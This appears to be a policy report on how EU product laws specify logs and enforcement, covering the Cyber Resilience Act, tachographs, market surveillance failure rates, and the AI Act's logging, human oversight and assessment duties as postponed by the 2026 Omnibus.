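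The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, almost ten weeks after reporting began. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out generic principles for managing security from a product's design until the end of its use. More than 30 others are being prepared, and the detailed requirements will be in those for particular product categories. The Commission requested the whole set in February 2025.

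The first standard should help a company organise its work and show an auditor that it did so. It is much less likely to specify which events a door lock must record. It gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

The effect of a gap in the standards depends on the product. Makers of ordinary connected products may assess their own products with or without standards. Makers of "important" products, which include routers, browsers, password managers and smart locks, can generally do so only if they apply cited standards or another recognised specification. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, much as under the radio rules. If a cited standard for one of these products doesn't cover logs by December 2027, that omission alone could require the maker to use a notified body.

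### Did fixing the format help?

| Law | Contents of the record | How long it lasts | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph Regulation | Listed data, defined entry by entry | Hauliers keep printouts for at least a year | No |
| Crash recorder rules | Listed data with timing and accuracy | Until overwritten; locked after an airbag fires | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions, safety software versions, safety-related decisions | Five years for interventions and versions; one year for decisions | The law provides no opt-out |
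| Cyber Resilience Act | "Relevant internal activity" | No period set | Yes |

Fixed formats made the device easier to check, because a laboratory can crash a car and see whether the file contains each required item. The maker and the authority may disagree about a measurement, but not about whether braking must be recorded.

Tachographs also helped officers prove breaches of the driving rules, but only partly because of their standardised format. The rules set numerical limits, so an officer who sees five hours of driving without a break can prove a breach. A fully standardised log of a robot's decisions would show what the robot did, but an authority would still have to argue about whether the robot was safe enough. Tachograph enforcement also has a legal minimum number of checks and thousands of trained officers, while the machinery rules have neither.

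Enforcement was inconsistent despite the shared format, as the figures from Latvia and Cyprus show. Crash recorders don't help settle the question, since the EU did not design them for enforcement against drivers. The machinery and cyber resilience duties have not started to apply, so there are no inspection results yet. The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a fixed format removes disputes about what a record should contain.

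The drawback is that even small changes to the tachograph specification require new law. The European Commission had to amend it so that the three-hourly position record used a measure of driving time that could not be reset. Hauliers also bear costs, since they have had to replace older tachographs with the second smart version in lorries that work abroad.

The rules for crash recorders are also slow to change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a proposed revision would raise sampling rates to ten a second and add the status of systems that warn a drowsy or distracted driver. EU law already requires both kinds of warning system in new cars. The new recording rules would become mandatory in 2029 or 2031, but the date is still undecided. Experts were still negotiating the next stage of data elements in May 2026, according to working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs'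 *UN Regulation No. 160*.

Carmakers don't have to wait, because the UN table's format requirements are minimums that they may exceed. The tachograph rules are stricter and let the device process only the personal data needed to check compliance with road transport law. A fixed list can therefore leave room for better records, but it leaves less room when the records are about a named person.

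## What inspections found, and what they can show about missing standards

EU inspectors usually find that more than half of the radio or electrical products they select for joint testing break at least one rule. Cited standards covered nearly all of these products, so a high failure rate alone is not evidence that standards were missing. No study appears to have isolated the effect of missing standards on enforcement. The inspection results still show how enforcement works when standards are available, and which other problems hinder it.

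### What the joint campaigns found

The national authorities for each product law meet in a cooperation group, and some groups run joint campaigns in which each country checks samples of one type of product. The radio group, ADCO RED, ran one on two-way radios. According to its *Report on the 11th Joint Cross-Border RED Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021), authorities in 17 countries each took 2 to 10 models from their own market, across the whole price range and including online offers. They checked the markings and declarations of all 89 models, requested parts of the technical file for 56, and tested 73 against the harmonised standards their makers had declared.

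The newest results are in the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026). Authorities from 13 countries supplied 88 toys, two-thirds of them bought online. Fifty-three failed laboratory tests, mostly because they transmitted too strongly or outside their permitted frequencies. When the authorities also checked warnings, markings and instructions, the number of failing toys rose to 71.

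The table sets these two campaigns beside eight others. The figures up to 2015 come from the European Commission's 2017 impact assessment for what became the Market Surveillance Regulation. The Commission also published the figures on LED lighting. EMC ADCO, the group for electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), reported on adapters that send data through household wiring in its *10th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2018*, on microwave ovens in its *13th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) and on USB hubs in its *14th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2021-22* (2023). The paperwork figure for microwave ovens comes from a summary by the consultancy Obelis, *EMC ADCO publishes its market surveillance report on microwave ovens*.

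| Products and period | Number checked | Failed overall | Failed on paperwork or markings | Failed technical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop power supplies, 2012–13 | 136 | 76% | 69% | 44% |
| Solar inverters, 2014 | 55 | 91% | 62% | 67% |
| Mobile phone repeaters, 2014–15 | 47 | 94% | 90% | 68% |
| Drones, 2015 | 79 | 92% | 82% | 51% |
| Powerline adapters, 2018 | 46 | 83% | 13% of declarations; no CE mark faults | Nearly 75% |
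| LED lighting, 2019–20 | 97 | 60% | No comparable figure | 25% |
| Microwave ovens, 2020–21 | 62 | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| Two-way radios, 2020–21 | 89 | 83% | 70% | 45% of 73 tested |
| USB hubs, 2021–22 | 78 | 53% | No comparable figure | 37% |
| Radio-controlled toys, 2025–26 | 88 | 81% | 61 toys | 60% |

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The overall result for powerline adapters comes from a second version of the same report, EMC ADCO's *10th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020), and the two versions differ slightly on how many adapters passed. Some campaigns were also very small. In 2019 six authorities checked 13 solar inverters, and three of the 12 they tested (25%) passed, according to EMC ADCO's *11th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2019*. Even if the authorities had drawn the inverters at random, that result would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about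 5% to 57%.

Ordinary toys did little better than radio equipment. Between 2014 and 2016, ten authorities tested 265 toys for children under three against the physical and mechanical requirements, which cover hazards such as loose wheels. Of these, 46% failed, even though the toys had a cited standard with a simple test.

### Why these samples overstate failure

Authorities look for products that are likely to fail. The EMC group chose LED lamps for a 2011 campaign after several authorities had received many complaints about interference with radio and television, according to EMC ADCO (2015). The radio group chose two-way radios because it presumed they had a high risk of technical failure. It sampled that category fairly broadly, so 83% may be a reasonable guide to two-way radios, but it is very weak evidence about phones or routers.

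Suppose shops sell 1,000 models of charger. Established brands make 900 of them, and 5% of those fail. Unknown sellers make the other 100, and 60% of those fail. Across the market, 105 models fail, or 10.5%. An inspector with money for 50 tests would sensibly spend it all on the unknown sellers and report a failure rate of about 60%. That rate is far above the market's because the inspector chose the chargers most likely to fail.

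According to the European Commission, national inspections between 2010 and 2013 found that 41% to 50% of the gas appliances checked broke the rules, while separate studies put the share across the market at 5% to 10%. The methods and dates differ, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough guide to how much targeting inflates inspection results.

The same caution applies to the annual radio statistics. Authorities carried out 11,491 inspections in 2022 and found breaches in about 60%, but the European Commission warned that most inspections focus on problem sectors.

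The overall rates also count a product as failing if it has any defect, so a missing address counts as much as an overheating battery. Between 2008 and 2016, national authorities recorded 38,946 investigations with a stated level of risk in their shared database. About a quarter found no breach, 32% found a low risk and only 6% found a serious one.

### Were failures more common where standards were missing?

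The sector averages show no effect from missing standards, though they are poorly suited to detecting one. In the 2010 to 2013 inspections, fewer than 18% of lifts and measuring instruments broke the rules, compared with 23% to 28% of machinery and 58% of electromagnetic and radio equipment. All of these sectors had cited standards by then, so the availability of standards cannot explain most of the differences between them.

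Comparing one sector over time would be better. Inspections during the radio gap of 2016 and 2017 are weak evidence, though, because most products that inspectors saw still followed the old directive. The same problem weakens a finding in the European Commission's *Report on the operation of the Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU* (2018) that reports from 21 member states showed no category of radio equipment with a low level of compliance. The failure rate was 58% before the gap and about 60% in 2022, which suggests that the gap did no lasting damage to compliance. This comparison is rough, because the earlier figure includes equipment without a radio and authorities choose new targets every year.

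In its campaigns, EMC ADCO defines technical compliance as compliance with an applicable harmonised standard. Without such a standard, the authorities cannot calculate a technical failure rate in the usual way. They might report fewer technical failures while a standard was missing because they had nothing to test products against, even if the products had stayed the same or got worse.

The most direct evidence is testimony from national authorities in the European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), which reviewed the general rules behind most product laws. They said that slow or absent citation of standards makes market surveillance harder and puts law-abiding firms at a disadvantage. Their view deserves weight because they carry out that surveillance. But the evaluation did not cover the market surveillance rules, and it gives no count of cases that authorities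 lost or dropped for lack of a standard. It also used alerts about dangerous products, but warns that market trends and national habits strongly influence how many alerts each country sends.

Records of disputes between countries are no better. The European Commission found in 2017 that authorities did not systematically notify each other of bans and other restrictions, and that those that received a notice often did little with it. A low number of disputes might therefore mean that countries agreed, or that nobody checked. Divergence can also occur when no standard is missing, as the tachograph checks showed.

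Researchers could use the radio directive to study the effect of missing standards. By 2024 the Commission had cited many standards for its radio spectrum requirements but only a few for safety and electromagnetic compatibility, whereas the old directive had 73 for those two. A researcher could count how many orders rested on each requirement before and after the change of directive, how many makers challenged them and how often neighbouring countries reached the same decision. The result would probably understate the effect of having no standards at all, because laboratories can still use the older ones as a guide.

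### Inspectors, money, online sales and penalties

The European Commission's 2017 impact assessment named fragmented enforcement, scarce resources, weak deterrence, and a lack of information among firms and buyers as the main causes of non-compliance. It did not include missing standards among them.

More than 500 authorities carried out market surveillance, each with powers only in its own territory. Over half of those that answered the Commission's consultation said that firms in other member states did not reply to requests for documents or corrections. In the 19 countries with usable figures, the total budget for this work fell from €133.4 million in 2010 to €123.8 million in 2013, not adjusted for inflation. Average staffing was at most half an inspector per million inhabitants, apparently counted separately for each sector.

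Money matters particularly for technical checks, because an official can read a label at a desk but needs a laboratory to measure interference. Even with a laboratory, authorities in the two-way radio campaign could not measure some properties of digital radios unless the manufacturer put the device into a test mode closed to ordinary users. A cited standard specifies what to measure, but it is of limited use if the inspector cannot take the measurement without help from the firm under investigation.

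Online sales make it harder to find anyone responsible. In the consultation, 58% of authorities said that traders selling online, usually from abroad, did not regard themselves as the maker, importer or distributor, and that this limited what authorities could do. Only one member state let its authorities shut down websites in a wide range of sectors.

LightingEurope (2025), the lighting industry's association, examined 275 products on websites, and all of them broke the rules on mandatory information. Of the 36 products it bought online and inspected physically, 29 broke the same rules. It sent 15 products, all LED strips or children's night lights, for safety tests, and all 15 failed. The association's members compete with these sellers. It ran no comparable exercise in ordinary shops, so the results show a serious problem online but not how much worse it is there than in shops.

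Penalties seem too weak to make up for the low chance of detection. Only 9% of respondents to the Commission's consultation thought market surveillance in their sector was a significant deterrent, and 46% thought it was no deterrent. When the Commission asked for the main reason for non-compliance, 33% chose unwillingness to comply, 27% chose ignorance of the rules, and only 10% chose ambiguous or overly complex rules.

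That last figure comes closest to measuring the damage from unclear requirements, and it is low. But the 239 respondents volunteered, and most sectors had plenty of standards at the time. It suggests that unclear rules were not the main problem in ordinary conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about a sector that had no standard yet.

These figures also predate the new Market Surveillance Regulation, which has applied since July 2021 and was introduced partly to address most of the weaknesses described here. The high failure rate among radio-controlled toys in 2026 suggests that the new rules have not solved the problem, at least for products that authorities already suspect.

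### Do gaps push authorities towards paperwork?

The European Commission observed that inspectors may spot formal defects more easily than technical ones. One could argue from this that authorities with little money would turn to checking paperwork while a standard is missing, because technical breaches are hardest to prove then, and return to testing once the Commission has cited a standard.

Paperwork defects are the most common kind in most campaigns. An early example, ADCO's *R&TTE Market surveillance campaign II*, found that only 12% of 150 short-range radio devices met the rules on technical files, while about 56% of the 169 devices tested passed. But the authorities had standards to test against in these campaigns, so the figures are only a baseline for comparison with cases where standards were missing.

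The results for powerline adapters are evidence against a simple version of the argument. Inspectors accepted all the CE marks and found faults in only six of 46 declarations, but nearly three-quarters of the adapters failed the interference tests. An authority that checked only the marks and declarations would have passed most of the adapters.

The 2026 toy results support the same conclusion. Of the 71 toys that failed, 53 failed in the laboratory, so only 18 failed on paperwork alone. But of the 74 two-way radios that failed, 43 had only a paperwork defect on record. This is partly because the authorities did not test every radio, and three of the 17 countries could not carry out technical tests. A lack of testing can therefore produce the same pattern as a lack of standards, and anyone who saw only the final figures could easily confuse the two.

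Pursuing paperwork would do less harm if bad paperwork reliably indicated a bad product, but a rough check of the published totals suggests that it does not. Of the 61 toys with defective markings, warnings or instructions, 43 (70%) also failed laboratory tests, compared with 10 of the 27 others (37%). (The Commission's article also gives the paperwork share as 63%, which does not match 61 of 88. If the percentage is correct, the contrast is closer to 67% against 48%.) Two-way radios did not show this pattern. Of the 62 with administrative defects, 19 (31%) also broke the spectrum requirements, compared with 12 of the 27 without (44%). Paperwork is sometimes a useful warning, but authorities still have to test. The European Commission's published report on a 2008–09 radio campaign concluded that this was also true when technical files appeared to be in order.

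Some formal defects may reflect firms' ignorance of the rules. In a joint statement to businesses, available from the European Commission, the radio authorities attributed failures to properly identify a product and its maker to an "information gap" among firms. Even with a cited technical standard, a small importer might not know that it must print its address on the box.

The claim that missing standards push authorities towards formal defects is plausible, but nobody has yet shown whether it is true. To test it properly, authorities would need to publish the legal ground for each order, not only the defects they found. In the toy campaign, they banned the sale of 22 products and asked firms to correct seven, but the Commission's article does not show how many of those measures were based on interference and how many on paperwork.

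### When a cited standard protects a weak product

A standard can help the maker of a poor product as well as the inspector, because a product that meets the standard as written is presumed to conform to the law. The clearest example is the phone radiation standard that France objected to in 2022 because it let makers choose the measuring distance. CENELEC had still not revised it in April 2024.

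The European Commission told the standards committees for radio equipment that their standards must be objective and verifiable, and must not give manufacturers "an excessive degree of freedom" in applying the specifications. It also raised the question of how standards treat measurement uncertainty, because a generous tolerance can in effect loosen a technical limit.

The rules of an inspection campaign can give manufacturers further protection. When more than one harmonised standard could apply to a two-way radio, ADCO RED had the authorities test it against the least stringent. The authorities also used an earlier version of a standard if that version was available when the product went on the market. This is fair to manufacturers, who were entitled to rely on either text, but some of the radios that passed might have failed a stricter test.

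An outdated standard can also favour older, weaker designs, which can keep the presumption of conformity. In the 2022 evaluation, the European Commission noted that makers who depart from a standard to introduce something new lose that presumption, even when the standard has fallen behind the state of the art.

This complicates any before-and-after study. If failures fall once the Commission cites a standard, makers may have improved their products because they now know what to aim for, or the standard may be lax, so that the same products now pass. Researchers could separate the two explanations by retesting products with a stricter method.

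## What the AI Act requires of logs and human oversight

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties on logs and human oversight to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the wording of the main articles on those duties. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it stood at the end of July 2026.

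Two kinds of high-risk system show how the duties differ. One is recruitment software that reads CVs, scores applicants and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The other is a remote biometric identification system that searches recorded video for faces that match a police database. The provider is the firm that sells the system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, here a bank hiring staff or a police force.

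Some of the requirements are precise enough that two inspectors working only from the text would reach the same answer. Others are open, because someone must first decide what counts as "relevant", "appropriate" or "effective".

### What a log must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This part is precise enough to rule out recruitment software that records nothing or depends on recruiters to type up notes.

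The Act leaves the contents of the log open for most systems. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The log must also give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider states that purpose in its instructions and sales material, so it has some influence over how much it must log.

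VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, describes the logging requirements as strict. The duty to keep a log is strict, but the requirements for its contents are much less so. As aai-institute's *record keeping*, a guide for engineers, points out, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The guide suggests identifying the datasets used to train the model, which goes well beyond recording events in daily use. A provider could reasonably disagree with this suggestion, because Article 12 refers to the system's "lifetime" without stating when that begins.

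Suppose the recruitment software marks down applicants with career breaks, and therefore more women than men. Each score looks normal on its own, so the problem appears only across hundreds of applications. A provider could defend either of two logs under Article 12. One would record only the time and score of each application, and would not reveal the problem. The other would also keep the CVs and the reasons for each score, which might reveal it but would mean holding a great deal of personal data about rejected applicants.

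The choice is harder for AI agents, which reach a decision through several steps, such as looking up records and calling other software. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, studied an artificial chain of four steps, two of which had no influence on the outcome. One way to find the decisive step is to have the system choose again at a given step, rerun all later steps with fresh randomness, and measure how much the outcome changes. In every run on this chain, the method gave one of the irrelevant steps exactly the same effect as the decisive one.

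Reusing the random numbers from the original run distinguished the two, although in about one run in ten the decisive step still seemed to have no effect. An investigator can reuse those numbers only if the log contains them, and Article 12 does not mention them. The example is constructed, and an inspector looking for risks may not need to know which step caused a decision. But it shows that a log can list every step in the right order without explaining the outcome.

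Remote biometric identification is the exception to this openness. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This precise list is the closest the Act comes to the tachograph rules, but it is much shorter and sets no file format or clock accuracy. The system does not have to record images that produced no match, so the log will help more in investigating why the system wrongly identified a passer-by than why it missed a suspect. Legislators presumably wanted to protect the people whose faces matched nothing. Police forces that search recorded video must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year.

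### Who keeps the logs, and who can see them

Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep any logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs of the recruitment software will usually be with the provider if it runs on the provider's servers, or with the bank if it runs on the bank's own computers. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU governance rules keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

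Control could be disputed where the software runs on a third company's cloud, or where the provider can read logs stored by its customers.

The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs but doesn't define how long is appropriate for a given use. A rejected applicant who complains after eight months may find that the firm has deleted the log. The authority would then have to argue that six months was too short for recruitment, and the firm could reply that keeping applicants' data longer would have breached data protection law.

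Under Article 18, a provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, much longer than it must keep the logs. The same period applies to its quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. These documents describe how the provider designed and checked the system, while the logs record what the system did. In the third year after a sale, a provider may therefore have to show an inspector how its logging function works, even though it may have lawfully deleted all the logs from the first two years.

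Article 21 lets an authority obtain documents and logs from a provider by reasoned request, but sets no deadline for the reply. It covers only logs that the provider controls, and Article 26 gives no matching right of access to a deployer's logs. An authority investigating the bank would have to rely on the bank's general duty to cooperate, or on the authority's general powers to demand information under the Market Surveillance Regulation. These will probably be enough, but a reluctant bank would have more grounds to contest a request.

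Authorities also have access to the data that the provider used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, has had sole responsibility since the Omnibus for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can also order these firms to keep data and documents, so it can stop them from deleting logs when the six months run out.

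For AI in machinery, only the provider's duty to keep logs is due to continue. The European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The list of articles to copy includes Article 19, which covers log retention by providers, but not Article 26, which covers it for deployers. A factory that holds the only copy of a robot's logs would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to keep them.

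### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority "without undue delay". It is unclear how much evidence triggers this duty. The instructions must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Deployers therefore monitor less effectively when these instructions lack detail.

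Providers have a broader duty under Article 72 to actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout the systems' lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply. The scale of this work only has to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks.

The original Act would have made this more precise by requiring the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties on Annex III systems begin. Legislators argued that the change would let firms fit the plan to their own organisation. It also removes one of the few standard formats that inspectors could have expected every provider to use.

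Article 73 has the most precise requirements of all these provisions. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
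| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

The deadlines are easier to apply to a death than to discrimination. If the recruitment software disadvantages women, it is hard to say when the provider became aware of an incident. It might have been at the first complaint, the first worrying statistic or the end of an internal study. The date depends partly on the quality of the log, because a provider with few records can remain unaware for longer.

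The postponement formally covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, not Articles 72 and 73. But those sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the two articles probably have little practical effect yet. Mahale points to a similar mismatch with Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That right has applied since August 2026, more than a year before providers must build the logs that could support an explanation.

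### What the human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The Act lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

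| Ability | What an inspector could establish from the text | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Whether the instructions describe them | How well the overseer must understand them |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output | Little | Whether a warning on the screen is enough |
| Interpret the output correctly | Little | How much explanation the overseer needs |
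| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the function exists | Whether the overseer has the time and information to use it |
| Intervene, or stop the system | Whether a stop button or similar procedure exists | What counts as a "safe state" after stopping |

Even the more precise entries are less strict than they look, because the system has to enable all five only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue, for example, that software that only produces a shortlist does not need a stop button.

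The central requirement, that people can oversee the system "effectively", is open to interpretation. A recruiter might be able to override any score but have only twenty minutes to review 300 applications, or four seconds for each. The system has all the oversight functions, yet the recruiter will catch very few mistakes. An authority could say that oversight has failed. The provider could reply that the law requires a system that people *can* oversee effectively, and that the bank gave its recruiter too little time.

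In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act's requirements into concrete checks. They listed seven for human oversight, including whether operators can supervise the system, whether they can take control, and whether the system records its actions in logs that reveal tampering. They classified all seven as "controls", which examine safeguards and procedures, rather than "tests", which measure performance. Their robustness checks, by contrast, include stress tests and simulated attacks.

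A system could pass all seven checks on Buscemi and colleagues' list without anyone measuring how often its overseers notice an error, though checking that an override works is still useful. Three of the checks concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, none of which Article 14 mentions. The team did not intend its list to be complete, and another team could easily produce a different one from the same article.

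Providers may also lack the information that overseers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on recruitment software built around another company's general-purpose model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the software's provider may not learn enough about the model to show that its product complies, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the software. Article 25 addresses this by requiring a written agreement on the information and technical access that suppliers will give. The agreement must follow the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so what it must contain is also unsettled.

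Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. An inspector can easily check whether a deployer has named somebody. Showing that the person lacks competence is much harder, because the Act sets no qualification, training hours or maximum workload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The provider and the deployer can also blame each other, as with the hurried recruiter, because each is responsible for a different part of the same result.

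The Act again sets a firmer rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must identify these people, but it does not have to show when each of them looked or what they saw. Two officers who checked the match independently could therefore leave the same record as two who glanced at the same screen and agreed.

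The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the settings where a false match could do the most harm. A country that uses this exception fully could leave the rule with little effect on its police.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the log to show what the overseer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The argument is persuasive as a matter of good design, since an authority can hardly investigate oversight without a record of it.

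This is less certain as a reading of the law. Legislators required logs to identify the human checkers for only one kind of system, which suggests that they did not mean to require this for the others. But every log must help the deployer monitor the system's operation, and overrides are an obvious sign that something is wrong.

### Who assesses the system before sale

Under Article 43, the provider of recruitment software always assesses its own product, whether or not it follows a cited standard. The same applies to nearly all the other uses listed in Annex III, such as education and credit scoring. If a standard is missing, the provider therefore decides alone what the open requirements mean, and no outside body checks that decision before the product goes on sale. For toys and radio equipment, by contrast, a missing standard can mean that a notified body has to assess the product.

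Article 17 requires the provider to state in writing, as part of its quality management system, which standards it applies. If it does not apply the cited standards in full, or they do not cover all the requirements, it must also explain how it will otherwise meet them. An inspector can at least start from that explanation, as with the technical construction file for electrical equipment, although the AI Act does not require a competent body to report on it.

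Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can need a notified body, as the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus. These systems identify people remotely, categorise them by biometric data, or recognise their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may assess its system itself. It needs a notified body if neither is available, or if it has not applied the available ones in full. Where the Commission has restricted the citation of a standard, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

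If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. A public authority then does the first assessment, but if it later doubts the system's logs, it may have to question its own approval.

For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment must include the AI requirements. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. One missing standard, for example on logs, could then force the manufacturer to use a notified body even if every standard for the product itself were in place.

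The Omnibus made this less clear. It kept the condition but added, in the same paragraph, that high-risk status "does not affect the choice" of assessment procedure. The condition will probably prevail because it is more specific, though a manufacturer could argue otherwise.

The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess the other systems in Annex III. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. A provider whose system keeps learning after sale therefore has a good reason to describe the expected changes broadly.

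### Fines

For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For supplying misleading information to an authority, which could include a doctored log, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. In each case, the limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small firms. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for failing to keep its logs, while one with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses.

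These are maximums. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures, so two countries could punish the same missing log very differently.

The AI Office can fine the firms it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover for breaching any provision that applies to them, including provisions not on the list of those for which national authorities can fine up to the same ceiling. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a firm that refuses to answer a formal request for information. These penalties could help the AI Office obtain a log, but it would still have to decide whether the log contained enough information.

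## How the AI Act's standards fell behind, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would turn the AI Act's open terms, such as "appropriate" traceability, into technical specifications. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and none on logs or human oversight.

### Two requests and two missed deadlines

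The Commission first requested standards for the AI Act more than a year before the Act became law. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the text, so the standards committee had to start from a proposal. Its deadline was 30 April 2025. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request. It kept the same ten subjects, including logs and human oversight, and updated them to match the final Act. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. No draft had yet reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment on a draft and national standards bodies vote on it. Probably no one expected CEN and CENELEC to finish in time.

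The Commission also set demanding conditions. The standards on logs and oversight must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Articles 12 and 14 and, where applicable, include test methods and criteria that an outsider can verify. They must not contradict the Act's definitions, and they may build on international standards only where those fit the Act's purpose, which includes protecting fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC had rejected the first medical device request in 2020 over similar conditions, but they went ahead with the AI request.

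These conditions matter for logs because international committees have worked on their own logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. A firm that sells worldwide would probably prefer to follow a single standard, but ISO/IEC 24970 gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites a European version of it. The European committee also can't just refer readers to ISO/IEC 24970, because it can't claim that a clause covers the legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard. The Commission wants drafters to avoid chains of such references.

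AI is also difficult to standardise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists several problems peculiar to it. An AI system may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once proves little. Its behaviour depends on its data, and methods for evaluating it are immature. These problems should affect the oversight standard more than the logging standard, because engineers have long experience of recording events in software but much less of measuring whether a person can supervise an AI system effectively.

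In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards, according to a summary of their announcement on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The measures allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. Normally the committee revises the draft after the enquiry and the national bodies vote again on the final text. Skipping the second vote saves months but removes the national bodies' last chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

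The aim was to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. At the time, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, so the standards would have been late even on the faster schedule.

### The AI Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission ruled it out within days, but on 19 November it proposed a postponement as part of a package to reduce administrative burdens (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

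EU legislators explained the postponement in recital 40 of the Omnibus. (Recitals give the reasons for an EU law. Courts use them to interpret its articles, but they are not binding themselves.) The legislators wrote that standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. They feared that keeping the original date would undermine the duties and make compliance much more expensive.

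Missing standards were only part of the problem, as with medical devices. When the Commission missed a deadline for guidance in February 2026, several member states still had not named their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A finished logging standard would have been of little use in those states without an authority to check compliance.

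The Omnibus postponed the duties on Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties on AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

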